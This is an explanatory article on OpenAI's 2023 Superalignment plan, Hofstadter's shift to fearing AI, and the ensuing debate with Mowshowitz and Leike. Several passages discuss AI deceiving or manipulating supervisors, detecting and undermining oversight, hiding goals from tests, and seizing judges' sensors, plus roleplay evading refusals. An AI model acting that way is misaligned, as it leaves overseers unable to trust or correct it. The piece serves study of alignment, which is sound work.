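# OpenAI's Superalignment launch and Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind, July 2023

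## The first week of July 2023 and what OpenAI announced

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced a research team called Superalignment. The team's job was to work out, within four years, how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then to the work. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team. Around the same time, an interview with Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spread online. Hofstadter had long doubted that machines would rival human thought any time soon, but he now said that AI would soon eclipse humanity and that this terrified him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported both in AI #19.

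### The months before

OpenAI's best model at the time was GPT-4, which it had released to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March. Capelouto (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’* that the model could write code, take images as input and read up to 25,000 words. It also beat the earlier ChatGPT on tests like the bar exam. In its launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on the day of the release, OpenAI said GPT-4 was at human level on various professional and academic tests but "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

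That month several technology leaders signed a letter asking AI developers to pause their work for six months. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Hinton had done some of the basic research on neural networks, the technique behind all of these systems, so his opinion was hard to dismiss. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on his employer, and he denied that he had left to criticise Google. Some of his worries were about the near term, such as convincing fake images and lost jobs. He had also changed his mind about how soon machines might become smarter than people. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and no longer did. He wanted scientists to hold off expanding AI further until they understood whether they could control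 it.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, Roose (2023) wrote in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton among them, along with the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Sutskever signed the statement five weeks before he repeated its warning about extinction on OpenAI's website, this time in the company's name.

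### Alignment, and why it leaned on human judges

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that AI systems should "follow human intent", which leaves open whose intent. The Center for AI Safety explained the announcement in its newsletter, noting that people want different things and that technical work would therefore need governance alongside it.

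Two more terms mark how able a system is. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI much smarter than humans. The newsletter offered a comparison for the size of the gap: a superintelligence might stand to humanity as humanity stands to chimpanzees, and that was the conservative version. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's name for aligning a system of this second kind. (It does not mean aligning something extremely well, a misreading the newsletter took the trouble to head off.)

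In 2023 OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In the usual version, a model produces several answers to the same request and people mark which they prefer. Developers use those preferences to train a second model to predict how a person would rate an answer. They then train the first model, over many rounds, to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT to avoid harmful content, and it usually worked.

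All of this depends on the people at the start being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They can do that for a recipe or a polite refusal. But suppose the model is asked to check a million-line program for security holes, and it returns a long report that finds none. A rater who could not have done the check can only judge whether the report looks thorough. Training on that rating pushes the model towards reports that look thorough, whether or not they are correct. Most of the important work done by a superintelligent system would be this hard to check. The Center for AI Safety added a worse case, in which the system deceives or manipulates its supervisors into approving of it.

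Leike and Sutskever gave this as their reason for thinking that existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence. They mentioned two other weak assumptions only in a footnote. One is that a model's good behaviour in training will carry over to situations it meets in use that training did not cover. The other is that models cannot detect supervision during training and undermine it. The second seems at least as serious as the point in the main text, because a model that can tell when people are checking it might behave well only while they check. More skilled raters would only partly solve this.

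### What the announcement said

Leike and Sutskever signed the announcement as authors, with Leopold Aschenbrenner and others from the team as contributors. They wrote that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems but could also lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They said it seemed far off but believed it could arrive "this decade", though they attached no probability to that.

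They also wrote, "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". It is unusual for a company to write this about the next step after the technology it is trying to build, which in OpenAI's case was AGI. They explained in a footnote that they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so they chose the harder problem of aligning a system much more capable than AGI.

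The goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years. Later that month, Leike told Daniel Filan (2023) in the podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the deadline was mid-2027. That would leave two or three years to spare if superintelligence came at the very end of the decade, but no time if it came early.

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as capable as a human researcher, and then run it at large scale to do the rest of the work. Leike and Sutskever called the goal incredibly ambitious and said they were not guaranteed to succeed. They were optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, they had increasingly useful ways to measure progress, and they could study many of the problems on existing models. They saw alignment as a machine learning problem and appealed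 to machine learning experts who had never worked on it to join. They wrote that new governance institutions would also be necessary, but that the team would work on the technical problem.

Leike and Sutskever wrote in another footnote that a solution had to include "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". If they could not reach a very high level of confidence, they hoped their findings would at least let OpenAI and everyone else plan appropriately.

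This standard is reasonable in that it stops the company from judging its own work, but it is also loose. OpenAI named no experiment that would settle the matter and did not say who belongs to the community or how many of its members must be convinced. The Center for AI Safety doubted that alignment was a problem anyone could solve once and for all. If that is right, the community might never be able to agree that alignment had been solved.

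OpenAI also planned to share the new team's results broadly, and it considered helping to make other companies' models safe an important part of the job. The team would add to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and economic disruption. Its staff would be people from the previous alignment team and other teams at OpenAI, along with new hires.

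### Twenty per cent of what

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. It is expensive, and in 2023 it was scarce, so the pledge of compute was the part of the announcement that outsiders could most easily treat as a test of OpenAI's seriousness. OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date" "over the next four years".

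OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", which fixed the total on 5 July 2023, and planned to spend that share "over the next four years". To use invented numbers, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by that day, the pledge was 20 units. If it had secured 1,000 units in all by 2027, the pledge would still be 20 units, or 2% of the total, whereas a promise of 20% of all its compute would have come to 200 units.

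Much of the coverage omitted the qualifier. A Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, carried a headline about "a fifth of OpenAI's compute power", and the Center for AI Safety wrote of "20% of OpenAI's compute". Mowshowitz and Leike both kept the qualifier, with Leike telling Filan that the figure was 20% of the compute "secured so far".

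Even with the qualifier, the pledge was imprecise. OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not turn the percentage into a quantity. It gave no schedule, so it could provide the whole amount in the fourth year without breaking the promise. It pledged the compute to "solving the problem", with the new team as its "chief basic research bet" and many other teams expected to contribute. It is unclear whether work elsewhere in the company would count towards the 20%.

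None of this makes the pledge small. The Center for AI Safety called it the largest single commitment to AI safety research by any leading AI company or government, while noting that Hinton had suggested about half of a company's resources as the right share. (Whether OpenAI delivered is another matter: Fortune (2024) reported, from half a dozen sources, that the team never got the compute.)

### The issue of 6 July

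Mowshowitz published AI #19 on Thursday 6 July 2023, the day after the announcement. He told Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it* how he came to write about AI. For about ten years he made his living playing and writing about Magic: The Gathering, a competitive card game. Then he bet on sports professionally, helped found a medical research start-up that failed, and worked at the trading firm Jane Street. In early 2020 he began blogging about COVID, and the posts became weekly updates that hundreds of readers depended on. When he stopped, he joked that he should write weekly AI posts instead, and his readers insisted that he do so. He has worried about existential risk from AI since about 2007, so he was not a neutral reader of OpenAI's announcement.

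The newsletter collects the week's AI news and argues about it. Mowshowitz says on the about page of his Substack site, thezvi, that he opens with what language models are and aren't useful for in everyday life, then goes on to harms and new products, and also covers catastrophic risk and the arguments over it. AI #19 follows the same order, from tips on using chatbots to a section headed "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone".

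Mowshowitz led with Superalignment as the big news of the week and called the pledge "serious firepower". He then asked whether the effort would turn out to be alignment work that could succeed, alignment work that could not possibly succeed, work that started out doomed but was able to change course, or "a capabilities push in alignment clothing". Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whether or not it makes them safer. The suspicion had an obvious basis, since an AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too. Mowshowitz did not choose among the four, writing that it was hard to know and that he wanted to take the time to get it right in a separate post. In that post, published within days, he welcomed the commitment but doubted the plan. Two weeks after the first report, he was covering Leike's replies in *AI #21*.

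The rest of AI #19 shows what else people were arguing about. About 150 European executives had signed an open letter against the EU's AI Act, warning that the draft law would damage their competitiveness without achieving its aims. Mowshowitz thought they were probably right about that and mocked nearly everything else in the letter. Valve, which runs the games shop Steam, was rejecting games with AI-generated art unless the developers could show that they owned the rights to the material used to generate it. Mowshowitz considered this close to a ban. Inflection AI, a start-up about a year old, had raised more than a billion dollars, mostly to buy chips. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the news and remarked that "the accelerationists were always going to win". Mowshowitz disagreed. Inflection was building an everyday product, which he thought was the best use for the chips, and he saw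 the danger as somebody later using them to train a frontier model. Further down, in the section on people who fear that AI will kill everyone, he introduced that week's newcomer, Hofstadter.

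## Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter teaches cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University, and many AI researchers trace their careers to his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). For most of his life he thought that machines could in principle be as intelligent as people, because a brain is a physical object and a computer can simulate one. He also thought this was hundreds of years away. In 2023 he abandoned that timeline, though he still thought such machines were possible in principle.

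### Rigid machines and strange loops

Hofstadter learned to program at 15, around 1960. The slightest typing error ruined a program, and one that did run might still not do what its author wanted. He understood AI as the art of making rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. He told Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of her podcast Getting2Alpha, that this goal "seemed infinitely far away".

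Hofstadter's theory of the self came from mathematical logic. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to base mathematics on a formal system in which no statement could refer to itself, because self-reference had led to paradoxes. Kurt Gödel got around the ban in about 1931. He gave every formula a code number, so that some statements about numbers could also be read as statements about formulas. Then he built a statement that amounts to "there is no proof of this statement in the system". If the system could prove it, the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the statement is true and has no proof in the system.

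Hofstadter thought a brain did something similar. At one level it is molecules doing chemistry, and at another it represents the world, including itself. He called this a "strange loop", and argued in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) that it makes a person able to say "I". He could imagine a strange loop in silicon as easily as in carbon, but expected it to need about as much complexity as a brain, organised in broadly the same way.

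This led him to predict in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent and not just a chess player. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded him that experts recognise kinds of position at a glance, and that a program could never make up for lacking this ability by searching through possible moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching through possible moves.

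### Public scorn and private dread

Hofstadter dismissed this in public. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he said in a 2013 magazine profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He argued that the program had taught nobody anything about how people play. In January 2018 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that Google Translate "doesn't even know that words stand for things". The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks later recalled in *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’* how happy he had been to read that essay.

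In June 2022, Hofstadter criticized GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it nonsense questions, and it answered them as if they made sense. Its answers included a world record of 18 hours and 33 minutes for walking across the English Channel, and a claim that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, the model had no idea that it had no idea. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

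The test was weaker evidence against GPT-3 than it looked. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* objected that GPT-3 could reply "yo be real" to a silly question if its instructions told it to. If so, Hofstadter and Bender had found out what the model did by default, not what it could do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was arguing about GPT-3 by email with Hofstadter and others. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he placed Hofstadter among those more impressed by its blunders than by its abilities.

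Hofstadter had been privately frightened for years. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis on analogy-making with him, describes a May 2014 meeting they attended with about 20 Google engineers in the prologue of her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Several engineers said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had got them into the field. Hofstadter then told them, "I am terrified. Terrified."

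His main example was EMI, a program that composed music in the style of dead composers. He once had a pianist play two mazurkas at the Eastman School of Music, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty guessed wrong. According to Mitchell, he was less afraid of AI becoming too powerful than of creativity and perhaps consciousness turning out to be too easy to produce, a "bag of tricks". He also mentioned the singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself until it far exceeds people. He strongly doubted it would happen, but still feared that it might and would leave his children "in the dust".

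Hofstadter only partly changed his mind in 2023. He had held the fear for at least nine years by then, but he had revised his view of how likely the feared outcome was and how soon it might come.

### What he told Kim

The interview with Kim went online on 29 June 2023. The first half is about Hofstadter's early interests and how he wrote his book. About midway through, Kim asked which of the book's ideas mattered most for AI now. He answered that people still didn't know what an "I" is, or what consciousness and thinking are, and then turned to what gives words meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random sentences. He thought its words meant nothing because they weren't tracking anything in the world. When a system's words match the world consistently over a long time, he said, people come to accept that they mean something.

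He said ChatGPT's words now did this "a great deal", though he had just seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. He argued that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it today's systems were. Each step is open to challenge, especially the last, since he didn't explain why a system couldn't think without being conscious.

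AI had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, from chess and Go to translation and even poetry, and Hofstadter said that watching his core beliefs collapse was "a very traumatic experience". He thought AI would soon eclipse humanity. Part of him expected this within five years, part of him within twenty, and part of him had no idea when. He could have accepted a handover to more intelligent successors if it took hundreds of years, but not if it took only a few. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, though he wasn't sure it would. Even if it didn't, he thought it would become as incomprehensible to people "as we are to cockroaches". He thought about this practically every day, and it depressed him.

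When Kim relayed a question about whether anything comparable had ever terrified a lot of smart people, Hofstadter immediately answered, "Fire." He suspected that people had already set the forest on fire, and he saw no way of going back.

### One direction, and a loop through the text

Hofstadter also said that language models are "feed forward", meaning that signals move through the network in one direction only, and that he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network. His surprise was natural, since he had spent decades arguing that the self is a loop.

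Hofstadter was right that signals travel in only one direction during a single pass through the network. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Signals from these tokens travel up through a fixed number of layers, and at the top the model gives a probability for each token that might come next. But then the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The output of one pass becomes part of the input to the next, which creates a loop through the text.

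Suppose someone asks a model for 27 × 14. If it has to answer immediately, it must do most of the multiplication in one pass through its layers, before it produces the first digit. If it shows its working, it can write 27 × 10 = 270 and then 27 × 4 = 108. Each result becomes part of its input, so it then only has to add 270 and 108 to get 378, and no single pass has to do anything hard. The model can write more steps for a longer problem, but its number of layers stays the same.

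Readers argued about how much this explains after Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, posted a transcript of the interview's second half on the forum LessWrong. One cited a 2020 paper showing that a variant of the transformer, the design behind these models, behaves like an older kind of network with built-in loops. Another answered that almost nobody uses that variant. Some thought the loop was too narrow to matter much, since each pass reduces everything the network has computed to one token. Others pointed out that the model also keeps its intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which can run to gigabytes. But those results feed only into higher layers. Anything the model works out near the top can return to the bottom only as a written token, which is why writing out its working helps so much.

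Developers now rely on this, training the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 to write out their working at length, in what is known as a reasoning trace, before answering. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell discussed an AI system that had solved the unit distance problem, an old geometry question from the mathematician Paul Erdős. She wanted to know how many tokens its reasoning trace contained, how many wrong paths it had gone down, and how it had recognised the right one.

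A loop through the text is still not a strange loop, and Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, dismissed it as "just dynamical feedback". He wrote that nobody had to build self-reference into these systems to make them intelligent, and that they learned to talk about themselves in the same training that taught them to talk about plate tectonics. He considered the reply that a strange loop might emerge in a model without anyone designing it, a possibility *Gödel, Escher, Bach* never ruled out. But he doubted that anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. He left open whether self-reference has something to do with consciousness. That will be hard to settle by asking the models, because they can give a plausible account of their own thinking even when it is wrong.

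### How people took it

Gwern posted the transcript because people who doubted that language models would get far had often cited Hofstadter as an authority. After reading Mitchell's account of the Google meeting, Gwern concluded that Hofstadter had been saying these things in private for at least a decade while sounding dismissive in public. Gwern wondered how many other experts were doing the same.

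The gap was probably smaller than that. Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000, and in 2002 he published an essay about EMI with "Doing My Best Not to Flinch" in its title. In 2014 he dreaded the singularity but thought it unlikely, so he could honestly write that the machines of the time were shallow.

Mowshowitz wrote in AI #19 that people who had devoted their lives to building AI never thought anyone would succeed, and used this to avoid thinking about what success would mean. He said each of them looked ahead only after coming across something that made AGI seem near. Hofstadter did tell Kim that he hadn't worried because the goal was so far off. But he was holding symposia on the subject 24 years before the interview, and was terrified at a Google meeting while still sceptical. The engineers at that meeting don't fit the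 pattern well either. Several of them expected human-level AI within 30 years, and Mitchell saw no sign that this frightened any of them. Mowshowitz was describing people who had become alarmed, so his pattern left out those who expected human-level AI but weren't alarmed.

Brooks came across the interview through an AI newsletter and telephoned Hofstadter. In his column of 13 July he reported that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights" out of the man whose scepticism had once cheered him up. Hofstadter had long argued that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. If someone says he never wanted you to read his column anyway, you think of sour grapes. Two years earlier AI couldn't do this reliably, Hofstadter told him, and now it did it all the time. Brooks objected that chatbots only piggyback on human thought, without any of the experience that people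 learn from. He still believed that by the end of the column, though "a lot less fervently" than a week before. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett, an old friend and co-author of Hofstadter's, later discussed the change of heart on another podcast.)

Mitchell had known about the fears for years and didn't share them. She thought at the time of the Google meeting that human-level AI was more than a century away. Her view has since changed, and she told Quanta that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get this far. But she told Benjamin Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that language models still lack the models of the world that people use to deal with novelty. She worries that people trust AI too much and hand over control to it, and she thinks it is wrong to call it sentient or scheming.

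Her best point is about how to test AI systems. In the Quanta interview she described one that was very good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them when researchers removed the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions gave away the answers. Hofstadter ran no such check before deciding that ChatGPT could think, or earlier, before deciding that GPT-3 couldn't. On what AI can do, though, later events have supported him. By September 2026 Aaronson was writing that AI outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks "that are well-defined enough to judge".

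Hofstadter's alarm was of little use as a forecast in 2023. His timeline of five years, twenty years or no idea ruled out almost nothing, and he had been wrong about chess. His view also wasn't entirely independent, since he brought up Hinton's regrets himself in the interview. His change of mind is stronger evidence about his own theory. His reputation rested on a detailed account of why intelligence should be hard to build, and he acknowledged that ChatGPT did things this account hadn't led him to expect. But he had no comparable expertise in whether AI would turn on people, and he offered no argument that it would.

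### The *Atlantic* essays and after

Soon after the interview, Hofstadter (2023) published an essay in *The Atlantic* that seemed as sceptical as his earlier views. A reader, Sami Al-Suwailem, had asked GPT-4 to explain in Hofstadter's voice why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and sent him the result for approval. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reported that Hofstadter found it "a travesty from top to bottom". He was baffled that intelligent people let such systems do their thinking for them.

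The essay came out on 8 July, nine days after the interview. Gwern thought it was a week older than the interview, which would make it look like the last of Hofstadter's old views. Hofstadter was both scornful and afraid, and in one passage, which *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes, he called language models "repellent and threatening to humanity". In a second essay that month, The Atlantic's *Learn a Foreign Language Before It’s Too Late*, he wrote that the singularity was the scariest thing about AI. Scorn and fear can fit together, since a system can write badly in someone else's name and still be improving at a frightening speed. The first essay's talk of a chatbot "chatting randomly away" is harder to reconcile with what he had told Kim about meaning.

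Hofstadter's fear of AI was as strong as ever in June 2025, when John Horgan asked whether it still scared him (Horgan, 2025, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*). He said yes, and compared humanity to a driver who hits a fog bank and steps on the accelerator for fun. In about 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether intelligent machines descended from us would count as "us". He later changed the year to 2093, and in the interview he wondered about 2033.

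Hofstadter had become much more doubtful about chatbot consciousness since 2023, when he told Kim that advanced chatbots seemed to have something that "merits the word I". He had been getting dozens of emails from people who believed that their chatbots had woken up, and in July 2025 Gary Marcus published one of his replies in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter wrote that the chatbot passages his correspondent had sent contained nothing like "genuine thinking". He heard only glib recombinations of science fiction, from systems that had absorbed thousands of stories about conscious robots. He wrote that being an "I" was about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death. No public statement of his from 2026 has come to light.

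## How the plan was meant to work, and the argument over it in July 2023

OpenAI wanted its automated alignment researcher to do most of the work of aligning a superintelligence, so that people would only have to align the researcher. Leike admitted to Filan that this was "somewhat crazy", since it meant using AI to solve a problem created by building AI, but he thought it was the best plan anyone had.

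### From one researcher to millions

Leike expected AI to take over his team's work one type of task at a time. He thought the rest of the industry would automate the ordinary machine learning engineering, like coding an experiment, running it and reading the results, whatever his team did. The harder part was deciding what to study in a field whose experts disagreed about almost everything. If AI could do 99% of all these tasks, the same staff could produce up to 100 times as much research. The team had about 20 people, and Leike doubted it would ever pass 100. He expected the growth to come from millions of AI "virtual people".

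Leike wanted to keep each task small. An AI that reads a paper and suggests the next experiment doesn't need long-term goals of its own, and people can combine many such answers into a project. A system trained on small tasks might be less capable than one trained on the results of whole projects. A company selling a chatbot might need the extra capability, but this system only had to be useful to OpenAI. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without thinking about the whole project. Leike replied that the instructions could include the broader goals, and that people could rate each suggestion immediately instead of waiting years to see how it turned out.

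The first automated researchers would work on aligning their successors better, not on superintelligence, and those successors would take on harder problems. Leike didn't know what the final solution would look like, though he hoped for mathematical guarantees. He wanted to know which techniques to use by mid-2025 and to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, which left a year for superintelligence. The team had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough, so the schedule depended on other people building a better model.

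### Training, checking and stress-testing

OpenAI divided the job of aligning the first automated researcher into three parts. The first was to find a training signal for work that people can't judge well. One source was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In the simplest version, a second model criticises the first model's output. A person may well miss a bug in a program the first model wrote, but if the second model points to the faulty line, the person only has to check that line. People with this kind of help can supervise harder work, including the training of better assistants.

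Leike liked this approach because the team could measure how well it worked, even on tasks where nobody knew the right answer. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a piece of work. They show people either the original or the copy at random, and measure how often people catch the flaw with and without AI help. They can also train the model to tell flawed copies from originals, and compare its success with how often its written criticisms mention the flaw. If it spots 90% of the flaws but mentions only 60%, its criticisms are omitting flaws it can detect. In an earlier OpenAI experiment this gap was surprisingly small, and the criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws. But the gap didn't shrink as the models got bigger, which worried Leike.

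The other source was generalization, meaning how a model behaves on tasks that nobody supervised. The team split existing sets of questions into easy ones, which a small model got right, and harder ones, then looked for ways to make a large model do well on all of them. Nobody understood why models generalized as they did. OpenAI had trained a model to follow instructions almost entirely in English, and it followed them in other languages too. ChatGPT learned to refuse to help with crimes, but people could get around this by asking it to play a role. In 2022 Leike had not wanted to rely on generalization at all, but by July 2023 he thought it might become reliable enough to use if researchers understood it.

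The second part was validation. An aligned model and one that only appears aligned might give identical answers in training, so the team needed tests that it hadn't trained the model to pass. It planned to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to use interpretability to look for problems inside the model. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of what each neuron in GPT-2, a much older model, responds to. Leike said most of the explanations weren't very good, but a computer could produce and score them for every neuron. He thought that alignment might be possible without interpretability, and that interpretability alone wouldn't be enough.

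The third part was to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether the tests caught them. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand. The team would give a model a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and train it to hide that goal. It would be reassuring if the model needed a lot of help to lie consistently. If it passed the tests easily, the tests weren't good enough.

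### Whether checking is easier than doing

The plan depended on people being able to recognise good alignment research produced by an AI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published in December 2022, Leike had argued that they could, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. You can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and a football crowd can tell who is winning. He also argued that if alignment research were an exception, human researchers would face the same problem, since nobody could convince anyone else that they had found a solution.

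His most relevant example was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept it. That is only 14.5 points above the 62.5% agreement expected if each committee accepted a quarter of papers at random. Mowshowitz thought 77% was pretty terrible, because whenever two committees disagree, one of them must be wrong. He also objected to counting hours, since most of the work on a paper isn't the difficult thinking.

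Leike himself listed exceptions to the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Work by someone who is trying to fool you is also much harder to check, and if you don't dare run a piece of code, it may be easier to rewrite it than to find what is hidden in it. The exception for deceptive work matters most, because that is what an untrustworthy AI doing research would produce. Mowshowitz likewise argued that even if checking is easy 99% of the time, a deceptive system would do its damage in the other 1%.

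### Mowshowitz's objections and Leike's replies

Mowshowitz set out his case on 11 July in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. He gave OpenAI's description of the problem an A+ but responded to the plan with "Oh no." Leike replied in a long comment on the post. Mowshowitz called it the best comment his blog had ever received and answered it point by point in *AI #21*.

Mowshowitz's first objection was that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an AGI and could do capabilities research just as well. OpenAI would therefore have to align an AGI before it could get the AGI's help with alignment. Leike said that automated machine learning research would happen without his team, which was only trying to make the first system capable of alignment research trustworthy enough to use. Mowshowitz was relieved, since essentially everyone he knew had thought the team was at least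 partly trying to build the researcher.

The reply mostly answers the suspicion that Superalignment was capabilities research under another name, though Leike did tell Filan that his team had to figure out how to automate the parts of alignment research that ordinary engineering wouldn't cover, which is closer to building the automated researcher itself. The reply doesn't make that researcher safe. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, had already complained that Leike never explained why it was fine for AI to speed up capabilities research just because that would happen anyway. Leike's best answer was that alignment is the smaller field, so it gains more if both fields get the same help. That depends on equal help, and OpenAI had pledged alignment only a fifth of its existing compute.

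Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, had a similar worry. He told Reuters that you have to solve alignment before you build human-level AI, or by default you won't control it. Leike replied that making a roughly human-level system trustworthy enough to help is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was human-level "and no more".

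Leike thought there would be time to notice, because models had been moving fairly slowly through the human range and GPT-4, he wrote, was perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. He also argued that an AI as smart as the smartest people should be able to solve whatever they could, and that if those people couldn't solve alignment, no plan that relied on people would work either. Mowshowitz objected that AI was already far better than people at some things, so a system that could also do everything a human researcher does would be superhuman overall. Leike never really answered this objection, which weakens his claim that people only have to align something about as smart as themselves.

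The second objection was that errors would build up along a chain of systems. If people align one system, which aligns the next, and so on, Mowshowitz expected their intentions to be distorted along the way, as in a game of telephone. If each step preserved 95% of what people intended, 81% would be left after four steps and 60% after ten. Leike replied that the plan didn't have to work this way. If the first system invented a better training method, people could use it themselves to train the next system or retrain the first. The intentions would still come directly from people, and the AI would contribute only the method.

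He compared this to writing the first compiler, a program that turns code people can read into instructions a machine can run. Programmers write a very simple compiler in machine instructions, then use it to build a better one, rather than writing a modern compiler entirely in machine instructions. Mowshowitz accepted that this avoids the telephone problem, but pointed out that a compiler with a hidden backdoor can put the same backdoor into every compiler it builds.

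Leike was right that errors don't have to compound. But his answer works only if people understand each new method well enough to check that it is safe, and this gets harder as the systems inventing the methods get smarter.

Mowshowitz also worried that testing would teach models to hide their faults. If developers keep changing a model until a test stops finding problems, the model may still have problems that the test can't detect. Leike replied that this depends on how much information about the test gets back into training. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, so if the team submits one model a week, at most 52 bits leak in a year. He added that researchers had been choosing image recognition models by their scores on the same test set for years, and the test was still useful.

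This was probably Leike's best reply, and Mowshowitz agreed that it was the right way to think about the problem. But he noted that the limit holds only if the testers report nothing except pass or fail. A developer whose model has just failed will badly want to know why, and a full explanation leaks far more than one bit. Limiting the bits also doesn't help if the model works out for itself that it is being tested. Mowshowitz didn't think the stress tests would cover everything either. He agreed that an AI should be good at finding the kinds of fault people had trained it to look for, but he most feared faults that nobody had thought of.

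The last objection was about measuring progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, had asked Leike how he would know if the team was failing. Leike said he would watch progress on each part of the research, the pace of AI development, and how well OpenAI aligned GPT-5, its next big model. Mowshowitz thought using GPT-5 as a measure would be "fatal", because methods could work well on it and still fail on anything smarter. Leike agreed that aligning GPT-5 wouldn't amount to aligning superintelligence, but said his methods had to start working before the automated researcher arrived, and GPT-5 was a good place to check whether they did.

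Failure on GPT-5 would have been strong evidence against the plan, but success would have been only weak evidence for it. Leike had written much the same in 2022: winning on "easy mode" doesn't mean you will win on hard mode. He later said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the field was still on easy mode, because its models weren't really superhuman yet.

### Other reactions that month

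Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, broadly agreed with Leike but saw a dilemma in how people would judge an AI's work. Judging its proposals before anyone carries them out is safer, but wastes anything the AI knows that its judges don't. Letting it act and then judging the results rewards it for making the results look good, and a capable enough system might do that by taking control of the sensors its judges rely on. Christiano didn't think either problem was serious yet, and thought it very plausible that AI could do a huge amount of research before the second became serious. Mowshowitz, who quoted the exchange in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, found that hard to believe.

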